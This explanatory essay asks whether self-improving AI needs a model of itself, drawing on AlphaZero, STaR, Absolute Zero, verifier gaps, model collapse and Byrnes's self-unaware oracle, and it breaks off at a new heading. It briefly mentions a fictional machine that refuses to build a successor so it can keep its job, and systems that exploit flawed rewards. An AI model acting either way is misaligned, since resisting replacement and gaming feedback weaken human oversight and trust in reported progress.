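# Whether self-improving AI needs a model of itself or can arise from input-output fitting

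## What the question asks

An AI system improves itself when its own outputs influence its later learning and its performance rises. For example, a chess program can play thousands of games against itself, learn from them and then beat opponents it used to lose to. Researchers disagree about how far a system can improve this way without a representation of itself. Some hold that improvement stalls or decays unless the system can inspect and simulate its own workings, and some with related views say it must act as an agent or have experience. Others expect ordinary training to be enough, provided the feedback is good and the system keeps getting fresh material.

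The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument requires the first machine to understand machine design, but not to understand or alter itself. Good expected it to be a large artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. He had, however, given the machine some knowledge of itself in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where people would educate it, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger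 and more economical machine.

### Systems, observers and the word "self"

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) gives the most usable definitions. It describes a closed system, one that takes nothing in from outside and lets nothing out. The system contains an agent, meaning any entity that has inputs and outputs and changes over time. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. If performance keeps rising, the system and observer together form an improvement process. That process is self-improvement if the agent's own outputs also influence its future learning.

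Because the system is closed, the agent can't learn from the observer's verdict. It has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a loss, a reward function or a critic. Such a substitute is often called a verifier, which is anything that distinguishes better outputs from worse ones, such as a game result, a proof checker, a test suite or another AI model.

Suppose the chess program runs in a sealed computer with the rules of chess and a routine that plays it against a copy of itself. The verifier is the result of each game. The observer is a tournament organiser who takes out a fresh copy every week, enters it against strangers and keeps the rating to herself. If the rating rises, the program is improving itself. But if the program has only learned to exploit one odd weakness that its copies share, its results inside the computer may look excellent while its rating outside stays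 the same. Schaul's three conditions for self-improvement (feedback, coverage and scale) are partly meant to guard against this.

Schaul also classes everything inside an agent as fixed, transient or learned. Learning cannot change the fixed elements, which in the chess program include its source code and training algorithm. Transient elements, such as the position it is analysing, disappear when the game ends. The learned elements are the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Much of the dispute is about which elements can stay fixed without limiting how far the agent can improve. Schaul notes that something always stays fixed, even if it is only the hardware and the laws of physics.

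"Recursive" self-improvement is harder to define. In the broad sense, each round's outputs become material or tools for the next, and the chess program qualifies because it learns from its earlier games. Schaul uses a narrower sense, in which the agent's outputs must be in the same space as its inputs and return as inputs, as when a language model reads what it wrote. The chess program arguably doesn't qualify, because its moves become new positions only through the rules of the game. In a different and more demanding tradition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is a system whose ability to improve itself grows. The chess program doesn't meet that definition because it gets better only at playing chess, not at improving chess programs.

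The term "self-improvement" is used loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists four different things it can mean: a model revising an answer on the spot, a model training on data it generated, a program rewriting its own code, and a system conducting AI research. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classifies changes by whether they last and what they alter: a change that disappears with the episode is local improvement, one that carries over to later episodes is persistent adaptation, and only a change to the procedures that generate and judge future updates is recursive development. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an "easy" version, in which AI researchers build a better successor, from a "hard" one, in which a system changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals.

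According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), "self" does not imply a single program working on itself, since a loop that runs through people, several AI systems and automated tests can be recursive too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, go further, calling the word "purely structural" and saying that "auto-improvement" would do as well. They describe three ways the loop can close: better code and designs, better data, and better division of labour among many systems. Their example of improvement through data is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman chess, shogi and Go by training its networks on its own play while its design stayed the same.

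The strongest claims concern improvement that is open-ended, meaning that it goes on, or goes on yielding new learnable results, without settling at a fixed level. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made this precise. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t tries to predict the one at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's prediction error and E for the average over chance. The sequence is novel if, whatever t and T you pick, some later artifact is harder still:

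for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if a longer history always helps:

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An open-ended system passes both tests. A television showing random noise fails the first because the observer eventually learns all there is to know about it. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the second. In the chess example, each week's version of the program is an artifact. A grandmaster who has studied the first fifty versions should still find surprises in later ones, but version 80 should surprise her less than it surprises a colleague who stopped at version 20.

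This definition includes a time horizon but not self-representation. Hughes and colleagues, for example, count DeepMind's game-playing agent AdA as open-ended for roughly a month of training, after which novelty began to plateau. They attribute this to limits in the range of tasks and the size of the network.

### Fitting, and two kinds of simulation

Input-output fitting is the procedure that one side of the dispute thinks sufficient. Take a function f with adjustable parameters θ, and n pairs, each consisting of an input x and the output y that ought to go with it. A loss ℓ measures how far the function's answer lies from y. Training lowers the average loss

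L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

by nudging θ again and again in whichever direction brings L down. For the chess program, x might be a position and y the move that the eventual winner played. For a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the next word or piece of a word. The usual loss is then −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what really came next. This is how developers pretrain foundation models, the large networks that learn from broad data and then serve as the base of other systems.

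When nobody knows the correct output, training can instead raise a score assigned to the system's outputs. Either way, no part of the design is meant to represent the system itself, though such a representation might form among the parameters if it happens to lower the loss. "Mere fitting" describes how a system learns, so we can't infer from the term what the system ends up containing.

"Simulation" also has more than one meaning. One is a simulated environment, a program that stands in for the world and generates training data. The rules routine in the sealed computer is a small example. AdA used a far larger one, with about 25 billion task variants in a three-dimensional world. Genewein and colleagues point out that wherever a good enough simulator exists, more computing power can be used to generate more data.

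In the other sense, a predictor simulates whoever would have produced the text, and it can do so without representing itself. If a language model is given the first twenty moves of a beginner's chess game and asked for the rest, the best prediction includes the sort of blunder a beginner makes, even if the model could have found a better move. If asked for the beginner's notes on the game, the model may well write "I didn't see the fork", where "I" refers to the beginner. A fluent "I" is therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge, and a simulated chessboard is no evidence of it.

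Both senses differ from a world model, which is an internal representation a system uses to predict how actions will affect its environment. The chess program has a world model if it can work out what the board will look like after knight takes bishop.

### Four grades of self-representation

In the most minimal case, a system reuses its own outputs as data. The chess program saves its games and trains on them. Those games contain information about the program, such as its favourite openings and weak endings, but the training algorithm would treat another player's games the same way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber (2026), calls even this a mode of self-reference, because the system's behaviour shapes the data that determine its future parameters. The survey distinguishes it from a more direct mode, in which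 the system edits parts of itself, such as its prompts, memory or tools.

To edit itself directly, a system usually needs a third-person description of itself, such as source code, logs or scores, which it handles like information about any other object. Suppose the chess program can now read its own code. It finds and fixes an error in the routine that generates castling moves, just as it might have fixed the same error in a rival's code. Good's 1962 machine would have been in this position after being taught how it was built.

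A self-model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict its own states, behaviour or abilities. Our program has one when it can look at a position and estimate the chance that it is about to blunder. Reading its own code isn't enough to give it this ability, since the code of a neural network is mostly instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers and reveals little about which rook endings will go wrong. The program doesn't need the code either, because it could learn to forecast its blunders from its past games alone. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make much the same distinction between a structural self-description, a blueprint from which one could build a copy, and a model of how the system processes inputs, makes errors and might be modified. When they write of a system simulating itself, they mean the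 second.

Self-location is a system's further knowledge that the thing it is describing or modelling is itself. A chess program might receive a bulletin that reads "Version 12 loses on time in rook endings." It could have version 12's complete code and predict that version's blunders exactly, and still have no reason to play faster until it knows that it is version 12. Good inadvertently gave an example in 1965 when he recalled a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. To refuse for that reason, the machine must understand that the job is its own and want to keep it.

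Wanting something is a matter of agency, which is a different property from having a self-model. In the stricter sense, an agent is a system that selects actions by their expected effect on a goal. By that standard, the chess program is an agent when it plays, because it picks moves by their expected effect on winning. This is true even at the start, when it only reuses its own games. It need not be an agent with regard to its own training, since it need not choose how it is trained. Conversely, a program that only prints the probability of its own next blunder has a self-model but pursues no goal. Much of the literature uses the term "agent" more loosely. Schaul applies it to anything one can unambiguously evaluate, and many authors apply it to any language model with tools.

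If the program uses its blunder forecast to decide when to think longer, it is using metacognition, which means monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking or learning. The metacognition is intrinsic if the program does the monitoring and adjusting itself, and extrinsic if a programmer wrote a rule that doubles the thinking time in every endgame.

Awareness, in what philosophers call the access sense, is information about oneself that is available for report and control. A program that reports "this position is risky for me" and slows down because of the same forecast has at least a little of it. Awareness in the phenomenal sense is felt experience, and none of the program's four accomplishments settles whether it has any. Good distinguished these questions in 1962. He answered the objection that machines without pleasure or pain cannot have motives by saying that homing missiles behave as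 if they were motivated, then added that perhaps machines could feel after all. Zhang and colleagues likewise insist that their "introspection" is a computational capacity and not self-awareness in the everyday sense.

### What "requires" can mean

The word "requires" can mean at least three things in the claim that self-improvement requires a self-model, and evidence against one version of the claim may not count against the others.

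The claim that self-improving AI needs a model of itself can mean that improvement is impossible without one. A single counterexample would refute this, but if the improvement must continue forever, no experiment can provide one, because every experiment ends. A chess program with no self-model might gain rating for a year and plateau the week after. This is one reason theorems matter as much as experiments in this dispute.

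The claim can also mean that, in practice, improvement without a self-model is too slow or too fragile. To test that, one could build two chess programs, only one of which predicts its own blunders, give them the same computing budget, and compare how quickly they improve and whether either one's performance collapses.

A self-model might also appear in every system that improves without contributing to the improvement. For example, every program that becomes strong enough at chess might come to encode where it tends to make mistakes, simply because input-output fitting produces such encodings. Finding a self-model in a successful system therefore does not show that the system needed it. Testing that would require removing or disabling the self-model and seeing whether the system improves less.

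### Who holds what

After Good, researchers took two approaches. From 1987, Schmidhuber designed systems that could modify their own learning procedures. This work led to the Gödel machine of 2003, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Others gave fairly simple learning rules more computation and more experience. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the usual reference for this approach, argues that relying on computation has consistently worked better than building in human knowledge.

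Zhang and colleagues make the most explicit case that self-improving AI needs a model of itself. They conjecture that, in their formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts out able to simulate and evaluate its own operation, a requirement they call the "introspection threshold." The claim is limited to that model, and they don't say that crossing the threshold guarantees better performance.

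Ren and colleagues call self-improvement "inherently self-referential", which makes self-reference part of the word's meaning. They class Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as an advanced learning system, not a truly self-improving one, because it learned from its results but its learning algorithm never changed. Schaul, however, treats self-play as a prototypical example of self-improvement. Ren and colleagues and Schaul could therefore agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it improves itself. But the formal definition Ren and colleagues give later is broad enough to include systems that only learn from their own data.

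Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if his three conditions hold, and a self-model is not among them. He still sees a role for self-reference, because an agent that can observe and modify every part of itself has, in principle, the highest ceiling. Any part that stays fixed limits what the agent can achieve. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the self-improvement loop will speed up or fizzle out, and they consider a shortage of good evaluation among the most plausible practical barriers. Steven Byrnes has sketched a question-answering system, or oracle, that would be "self-unaware" by design.

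Others think self-improvement requires something other than self-knowledge. Hughes and colleagues doubt that training on ever larger fixed datasets will produce open-endedness, and think a system must create, refute and refine its own knowledge while interacting with a source of evidence. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, defends the most demanding view. He argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, and that this requires an experiencing agent to map physical reality onto symbols. If he is right, a chess program could read its own code, predict its mistakes and identify itself as version 12, and still be limited to concepts that came from people.

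## Self-play and self-training: learning from one's own filtered outputs

The best evidence that input-output fitting is enough comes from systems that have improved themselves this way. A model produces outputs, a verifier checks them, and training fits the model to the outputs that did well. The improved model then produces the next batch. None of the systems described here has a component for representing itself, and one of them went from random moves to beating champion programs within a day.

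### AlphaZero

The chess program in the previous section is a simplified version of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained separately on chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero consists of a neural network, a search procedure and the rules of the game. The network takes a position s and returns two estimates:

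(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. Training starts with random parameters θ, so at first neither p nor v is useful.

To choose a move, the search explores 800 lines of play from the current position. It favours moves it has rarely tried, moves the network gives a high probability, and moves that have led to positions with a high v. The number of times it tried each first move gives a new list of probabilities, π. This list is usually better than p because the search has looked at where the moves lead. AlphaZero picks its move from π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the rules end the game and score it. The result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

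Training then adjusts θ to lower the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term falls as v comes closer to the real result, and the second as p comes closer to π. The third, weighted by a constant c, keeps the parameters small. The network gradually learns to guess immediately what the search found by exploring 800 lines. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

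Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 training steps. Training the chess version took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games and another 64 training the network. After four hours its rating passed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and the finished program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. The shogi version lost eight of 100 games to the champion program Elmo. During training, the chess version discovered the twelve most common human openings without being shown them.

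AlphaZero's training changed only its network's weights, θ. The designers fixed the rules, the grid that encodes the board, the shape of the network, the search procedure, the loss, the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, and the length at which a game counts as a draw. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well, so the parts of AlphaZero that work across games are ones that its training could not change.

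AlphaZero also had no way of checking whether it was getting better. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had a crude check in which each new version played the best earlier version and replaced it only if it won by a set margin. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always generated games with its latest parameters. They rated its progress using evaluation games that they ran for their own information.

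In AlphaZero, v predicts the results of the system's own games and p predicts what its own search will choose, so one could argue that it has a self-model. But the training procedure would treat another player's games and searches in exactly the same way, and the network has no input or output that marks these predictions as being about itself. If they do amount to a self-model, it is a by-product of fitting the network to good moves and correct results, and the improvement would still come from that fitting.

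### STaR

AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator of its world, and most reasoning in ordinary language has no such simulator. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", used an answer key instead. It started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each.

Ten worked examples in the prompt show GPT-J how to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model then writes reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions. A filter keeps the reasoning only if the final answer matches the answer key. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on the reasoning that was kept. The new model attempts all the questions again, and the cycle repeats until performance stops rising.

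Each round fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting. Only the model's own successful outputs pass from one round to the next, and they are the most minimal grade of self-representation. *AdaSTaR* (2025) describes some later variants that instead continue training the previous round's model.

In this loop, a question that the model never answers correctly contributes nothing to training, so the model stops improving when it solves no new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalization. For each failed question, they give the model the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then add this reasoning to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

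With worked examples alone, GPT-J answered 36.6% of a held-out set of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Fine-tuning it directly on the answers, with no reasoning, raised this to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose by fewer percentage points, from 5.8% with direct fine-tuning to 10.7% with STaR. Accuracy rose most on addition, where GPT-J began below 1% on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. After 16 rounds, it answered 89.5% of sums of one to five digits correctly.

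People wrote the commonsense questions and the answer key. These stayed the same during training, as did the filter and the fine-tuning procedure. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as having "a fixed 'expert'", and they show that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

STaR may even make a model's knowledge of itself worse. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), this style of training often makes calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, much worse. A model can then become more accurate while its estimate of its own accuracy deteriorates. This is hard to reconcile with the view that better self-knowledge drives the improvement, at least over the few rounds that such experiments run.

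### How much a filter helps

STaR has many successors, yet *RL-STaR* (2024) calls the theory of why it works largely unexplored. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and gets 300 right and 700 wrong. A verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, which leaves 285 right answers and 70 wrong ones. About 80% of the new training data is then right, compared with 30% of the model's original answers, even though the verifier makes mistakes in both directions.

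In general, let q be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the odds of being right are

q/(1 − q) × a/b.

In the example, the odds that an answer is correct start at 3 to 7. Multiplying them by a/b = 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 raises them to about 4 to 1. If the two acceptance rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and filtering doesn't improve the data, because the verifier discards answers at random. If the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, the data get worse.

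The formula does not depend on how the model represents itself. It gives the same result whether the answers come from the model being trained or from another source.

It also explains one of STaR's limits. STaR is meant to collect sound reasoning but can check only the final answer. Suppose sound reasoning always reaches the right option and unsound reasoning picks one at random. With five options, filtering multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by five, but with two options it only doubles them. Zelikman and colleagues report that many poor rationales pass the filter when a lucky guess is likely, as on yes-or-no questions.

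### Absolute Zero

STaR's supply of questions is finite and comes from people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit by having one language model both set the tasks and solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the tasks and the solutions.

Each task concerns a short program, an input and the resulting output. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and input and must predict the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and output and must find an input that produces that output. In an induction task, it gets some input-output pairs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on hidden examples.

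A round begins with a prompt containing several of the model's own past tasks and an instruction to propose a different one. For a deduction or abduction task, the model proposes a program and an input. The interpreter runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes, gives two different outputs or uses a forbidden package. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so nobody has to write one. The model then tries to solve the accepted tasks, and the interpreter checks its solutions. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded outputs more likely, both when the model proposes tasks and when it solves them. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

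The trained models were tested on coding and mathematics benchmarks written by people. Training raised the overall average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated examples, scored 48.6. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, which is more surprising because every training task was about code. Some models trained only on mathematics still did better on the mathematics benchmarks, with averages as high as 44.3.

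Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at three billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting model, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that used human-made data.

"Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training. The base models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, and couldn't have proposed a valid program without it. The interpreter, the three task types, the prompts, the reward formulas and the learning algorithm all stayed fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a later system might learn how to turn proposals into tasks, but the designers decided how to do this in their system.

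### Does the task-setter track its own ability?

The task-setter's reward in Absolute Zero might seem to require a self-model. The task-setter earns nothing for a task that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong, and otherwise earns a reward equal to the solver's failure rate on that task. Because the same network sets and solves the tasks, it earns high rewards by finding tasks near the limit of its own ability.

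Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula favours harder tasks than this suggests. Let s be the solver's true chance of success on a task, and n the number of attempts used to estimate it. The reward is the observed failure rate, except that it drops to zero when every attempt fails. The expected reward is therefore

(1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ,

which is highest at s = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)). With two attempts, the best task is one that the solver gets right half the time. With eight attempts the figure is about 26%, and with 64 attempts about 6%. The ideal task is one that the solver only just manages to solve within the allotted attempts.

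A task that once earned a high reward earns none after the solver has mastered it, so the task-setter's proposals must change as the solver improves. This could happen without any representation of the solver's ability. Reinforcement learning makes recently rewarded kinds of task more likely and stops reinforcing the others, so the proposals would follow the solver's ability with a delay. Alternatively, the network might have learned which programs it tends to get wrong and use this to choose its tasks, which would be a self-model in the full sense.

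The two explanations make different predictions. If the network has a self-model, it should be able to estimate its chance of success on an unfamiliar type of program before it makes any attempts. It should also pick better tasks for itself than for a different model of similar overall strength. Zhao and colleagues ran neither test. They did run variants of the system without some of its parts, starting from the plain Qwen2.5-7B model:

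| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Task-setter prompted but not trained | 45.4 |
| No past tasks shown to the task-setter | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

Training the task-setter added 1.4 points out of a total gain of 7, so whatever it learned from its reward about the solver's ability accounts for about a fifth of the improvement. Showing it some of its own past tasks added more, 3 points, and only requires the system to store its outputs. The numbers come from one model and seemingly one run of each version, so small differences may be noise. They also don't rule out that the untrained task-setter has some sense of its ability, because it shares its parameters with a solver that is still learning.

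The monitoring is extrinsic, because ordinary code written by the designers counts the solver's successes and calculates the reward. If the network has a model of its own ability, that model developed on top of a procedure that already worked without one.

### Three conditions and a mathematical example

Schaul generalises from systems like these to three conditions for self-improvement in a closed system: feedback, coverage and scale. Feedback must carry enough information to learn from and must stay aligned with what the outside observer cares about. He stresses that reinforcement learning can correct behaviour but not the feedback itself, so a flaw in the reward remains and the system can exploit it. Coverage means that the system keeps producing data across the whole range on which the observer will assess it. Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because the system may never produce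 the right answer, even if the verifier would always select it. Scale means enough memory and computation.

His example is a sealed system that works on mathematics. An observer outside it wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The system contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a program such as Lean that checks proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the first collection. Over time it may learn to break theorems into parts and to state lemmas that it can reuse. It could then prove more and more statements, eventually including the Riemann hypothesis.

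The agent does not need a description of itself to do this. It needs to identify useful lemmas, which requires knowledge about mathematics. A lemma's usefulness depends partly on what the agent can already prove, but the agent can test whether a lemma helps by trying it and checking whether the proof succeeds.

The example shows what such a system could look like, but Schaul calls it hypothetical. His position paper says that the three conditions are sufficient but doesn't prove it, and the section that introduces them calls them *necessary* conditions. If they are only necessary, a self-model could turn out to be a fourth. He also concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, since a proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid. For language in general, he thinks no current training method provides good enough feedback for a closed system to improve indefinitely.

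### Where a model's own judgement runs out

Often there is no proof checker, interpreter or answer key. A model can then try to judge its own answers, on the theory that checking is easier than producing. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far this goes. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in average score that comes from filtering a generator f's answers through a verifier g:

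gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

where J is the average score. If the model in the earlier illustration has a 30% chance on every problem, its gap is about 50 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the filtered answers are no better than the unfiltered ones, so there is nothing to gain by training on them.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models in several families, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. They then had models check the answers using methods such as labelling each one correct or incorrect, or scoring it from 1 to 10 with reasons. On grade-school and competition mathematics, almost no method gave the smallest models a positive gap. With the more stable methods, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with pretraining compute. On factual trivia, the gap stayed below one percentage point even for a model with 72 billion parameters,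 presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited. One of them solved about 9% of puzzles before filtering, and filtering added 17 percentage points.

On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of the cycle. It shrank at a similar rate in models with seven billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's apparent progress came from the models learning to put their answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning.

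Extending the earlier illustration shows one way this can happen. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers because it always misses certain kinds of mistakes, and it rejects all other wrong answers. After one round the model is right 80% of the time, but all its remaining errors are ones the verifier misses. In the next round the verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 100% of the wrong ones. The share of right answers slips to just under 80%, and further rounds can't help.

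One result suggests that a better verifier would do more to fix this than a self-model. Song and colleagues also had models check each other's answers, and for any given generator the gap grew as the verifier became more capable. If special knowledge of one's own mistakes mattered most, a model should be hard to beat as the judge of its own work, but a larger model did better. The comparison isn't perfect, since nobody compared each model with a different model of equal capability. The models also judged their own work generously, and the most common score for every model tested was 10 out of 10.

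When a model is its own verifier, however, the two remedies overlap. A self-model that identified which mistakes the model tends to overlook would make it a better verifier, because it could discount its own approval in those cases. An outside check that catches the same mistakes would help as much. Combining several imperfect checks also helped in Song and colleagues' experiments, and this requires no self-knowledge. The measurements don't show whether a stronger verifier would be enough to get past plateaus like these or whether, as some theorists infer from them, a fixed loop must eventually give way to one that the system directs itself.

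### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model can improve when it is the only source of both the answers and the judgements. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that self-training can't create information the model did not already contain. They propose that self-training instead makes the model's existing knowledge easier to access, which they call "sharpening".

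Their simplest version uses the model's own probabilities as the reward. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the original model gives to a complete answer y to the question x. The reward is

r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

and a sharpened model is one that returns answers for which this reward is as high as possible. It may seem odd that a model needs training to produce its own most probable answer. But language models write one word or word-piece at a time, and the likeliest beginning needn't lead to the likeliest whole. Suppose a model starts an answer with "Seven" 60% of the time and with "Nine" 40% of the time. After "Seven" it divides evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After "Nine" it always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A procedure that picks the likeliest word at each step begins with "Seven" and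 misses the likeliest answer. Finding that answer is computationally intractable in the worst case, while calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers and kept the one with the highest probability. This often worked better than picking the most likely word at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then gave the model some of the same benefit. They also prove that the fine-tuning method works only if the original model already assigns enough probability to good answers, a requirement they call coverage. A reinforcement-learning variant that deliberately explores unusual answers can work without coverage.

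Of all the methods in this section, sharpening comes closest to improvement through self-knowledge, because its reward measures the model's own certainty. The monitoring is still extrinsic, since a fixed procedure reads off the probabilities and selects the answers. But the method depends on a link between certainty and correctness. If training weakens this link, as *EpiCaR* reports for STaR-style methods, a loop that uses certainty as its reward may gradually make that reward unreliable, a problem that a loop with an answer key doesn't have.

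But better self-knowledge would not remove the limit. A model with an exact measure of its own certainty about everything could extract all its latent knowledge, but to improve further it would need a source of correction other than its own judgement, such as the results of running a program.

### Model collapse

Without any filter, self-training can make a model worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect, known as model collapse, in 2024. It can start when rare outputs are missing from the training data by chance. Suppose a model plays a rare but sound chess opening in one game out of 100, and its successor learns from 100 of its games. The chance that none of those games includes the opening is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a successor that copies the observed frequencies exactly will never play it, and neither will any later generation. With thousands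 of rare openings, each generation plays fewer of them than the last.

According to Song and colleagues, a reliable verifier is one of the most effective safeguards against errors accumulating as each generation copies the last. But it can't bring back the lost opening, because it only judges games that have been played. Preventing this loss requires coverage, Schaul's second condition, which the systems described above handle with fixed rules. AlphaZero adds random noise to its choice of moves, and Absolute Zero prompts its model to propose tasks unlike the earlier ones. A system could also monitor which openings were disappearing from its play. It would need a record of its games, which is a third-person description of itself, and a simple counting program could keep that record.

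### New abilities or old ones

Filtering can narrow a model's range even as its scores improve. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Over successive rounds of self-improvement, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 20% of the time before training, then always solve one and never solve the other afterward. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 20% to 50%. But given 20 attempts per problem, the old model would have a 99% chance of solving each one, while the new model would still solve only one of the two.

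The same test is central to a dispute that began in 2025 about reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the method Absolute Zero uses. Sceptics argue that this training makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If they are right, the original model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts. Others argue that long training on hard tasks can build up solutions the original model would practically never have produced, because each success makes the next, harder task reachable.

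Absolute Zero's benchmark results can't settle this, since they are based on one answer per problem. STaR's results on addition fit the second view somewhat better. Without rationalization, the model generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add numbers one digit shorter. When Zelikman and colleagues later introduced longer sums into training, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never seen. But they didn't test how often the original GPT-J would have solved such sums in thousands of attempts, and they had used rationalization, which gives the model the answers.

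AlphaZero is a much harder case for the sceptic, because its untrained network did not, in any useful sense, already have the ability to play its best games. The network gave some probability to every legal move, so it could in principle have produced those games. But if there are about 30 legal moves in each position, the chance of producing a particular sequence of 60 moves at random is about one in 10⁸⁸. AlphaZero acquired the ability by fitting its network to the results of gradually improving searches, with a verifier that was never wrong about who had won.

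## Improvement by a system with no concept of itself

AlphaZero, STaR and Absolute Zero improved without any part designed to represent the system itself, but nobody tried to stop such a representation from forming. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes preventing it. He describes a system that learns to predict missing pieces of data and has no concept of "me" in its model of the world. He claims that people could use it to invent technology, and even for recursive self-improvement. He labelled the post preliminary brainstorming and withdrew parts of it when commenters pressed him.

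### The proposal

Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. He imagines one running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might learn from news stories that an AI project is using a supercomputer in Mexico, and might even read the project's source code and work out roughly how that AI behaves. But nothing in its world model would mark that AI as the one doing the modelling, so the system would lack self-location. It can still have a self-model, because its third-person description of the AI in Mexico would let it predict its own behaviour.

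The operators therefore can't ask it what "you" would do. A simple interface program would look for a cancer cure by searching the world model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. People would then read the scenario and try the treatment. Improving the machine would work the same way. Byrnes imagines holding up a giant mirror to it and asking, "How might scientists make this type of system better?" The operators could also film it doing a calculation and feed it the film to make its model of such machines more accurate.

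The argument has four premises:

1. Learning to predict enough data can produce a rich world model without self-location.
2. Such a model can describe improvements to a system that it does not identify as itself.
3. Someone carries out the improvements.
4. The improved system answers the question again, and the process repeats.

### Can a predictor remain ignorant of itself?

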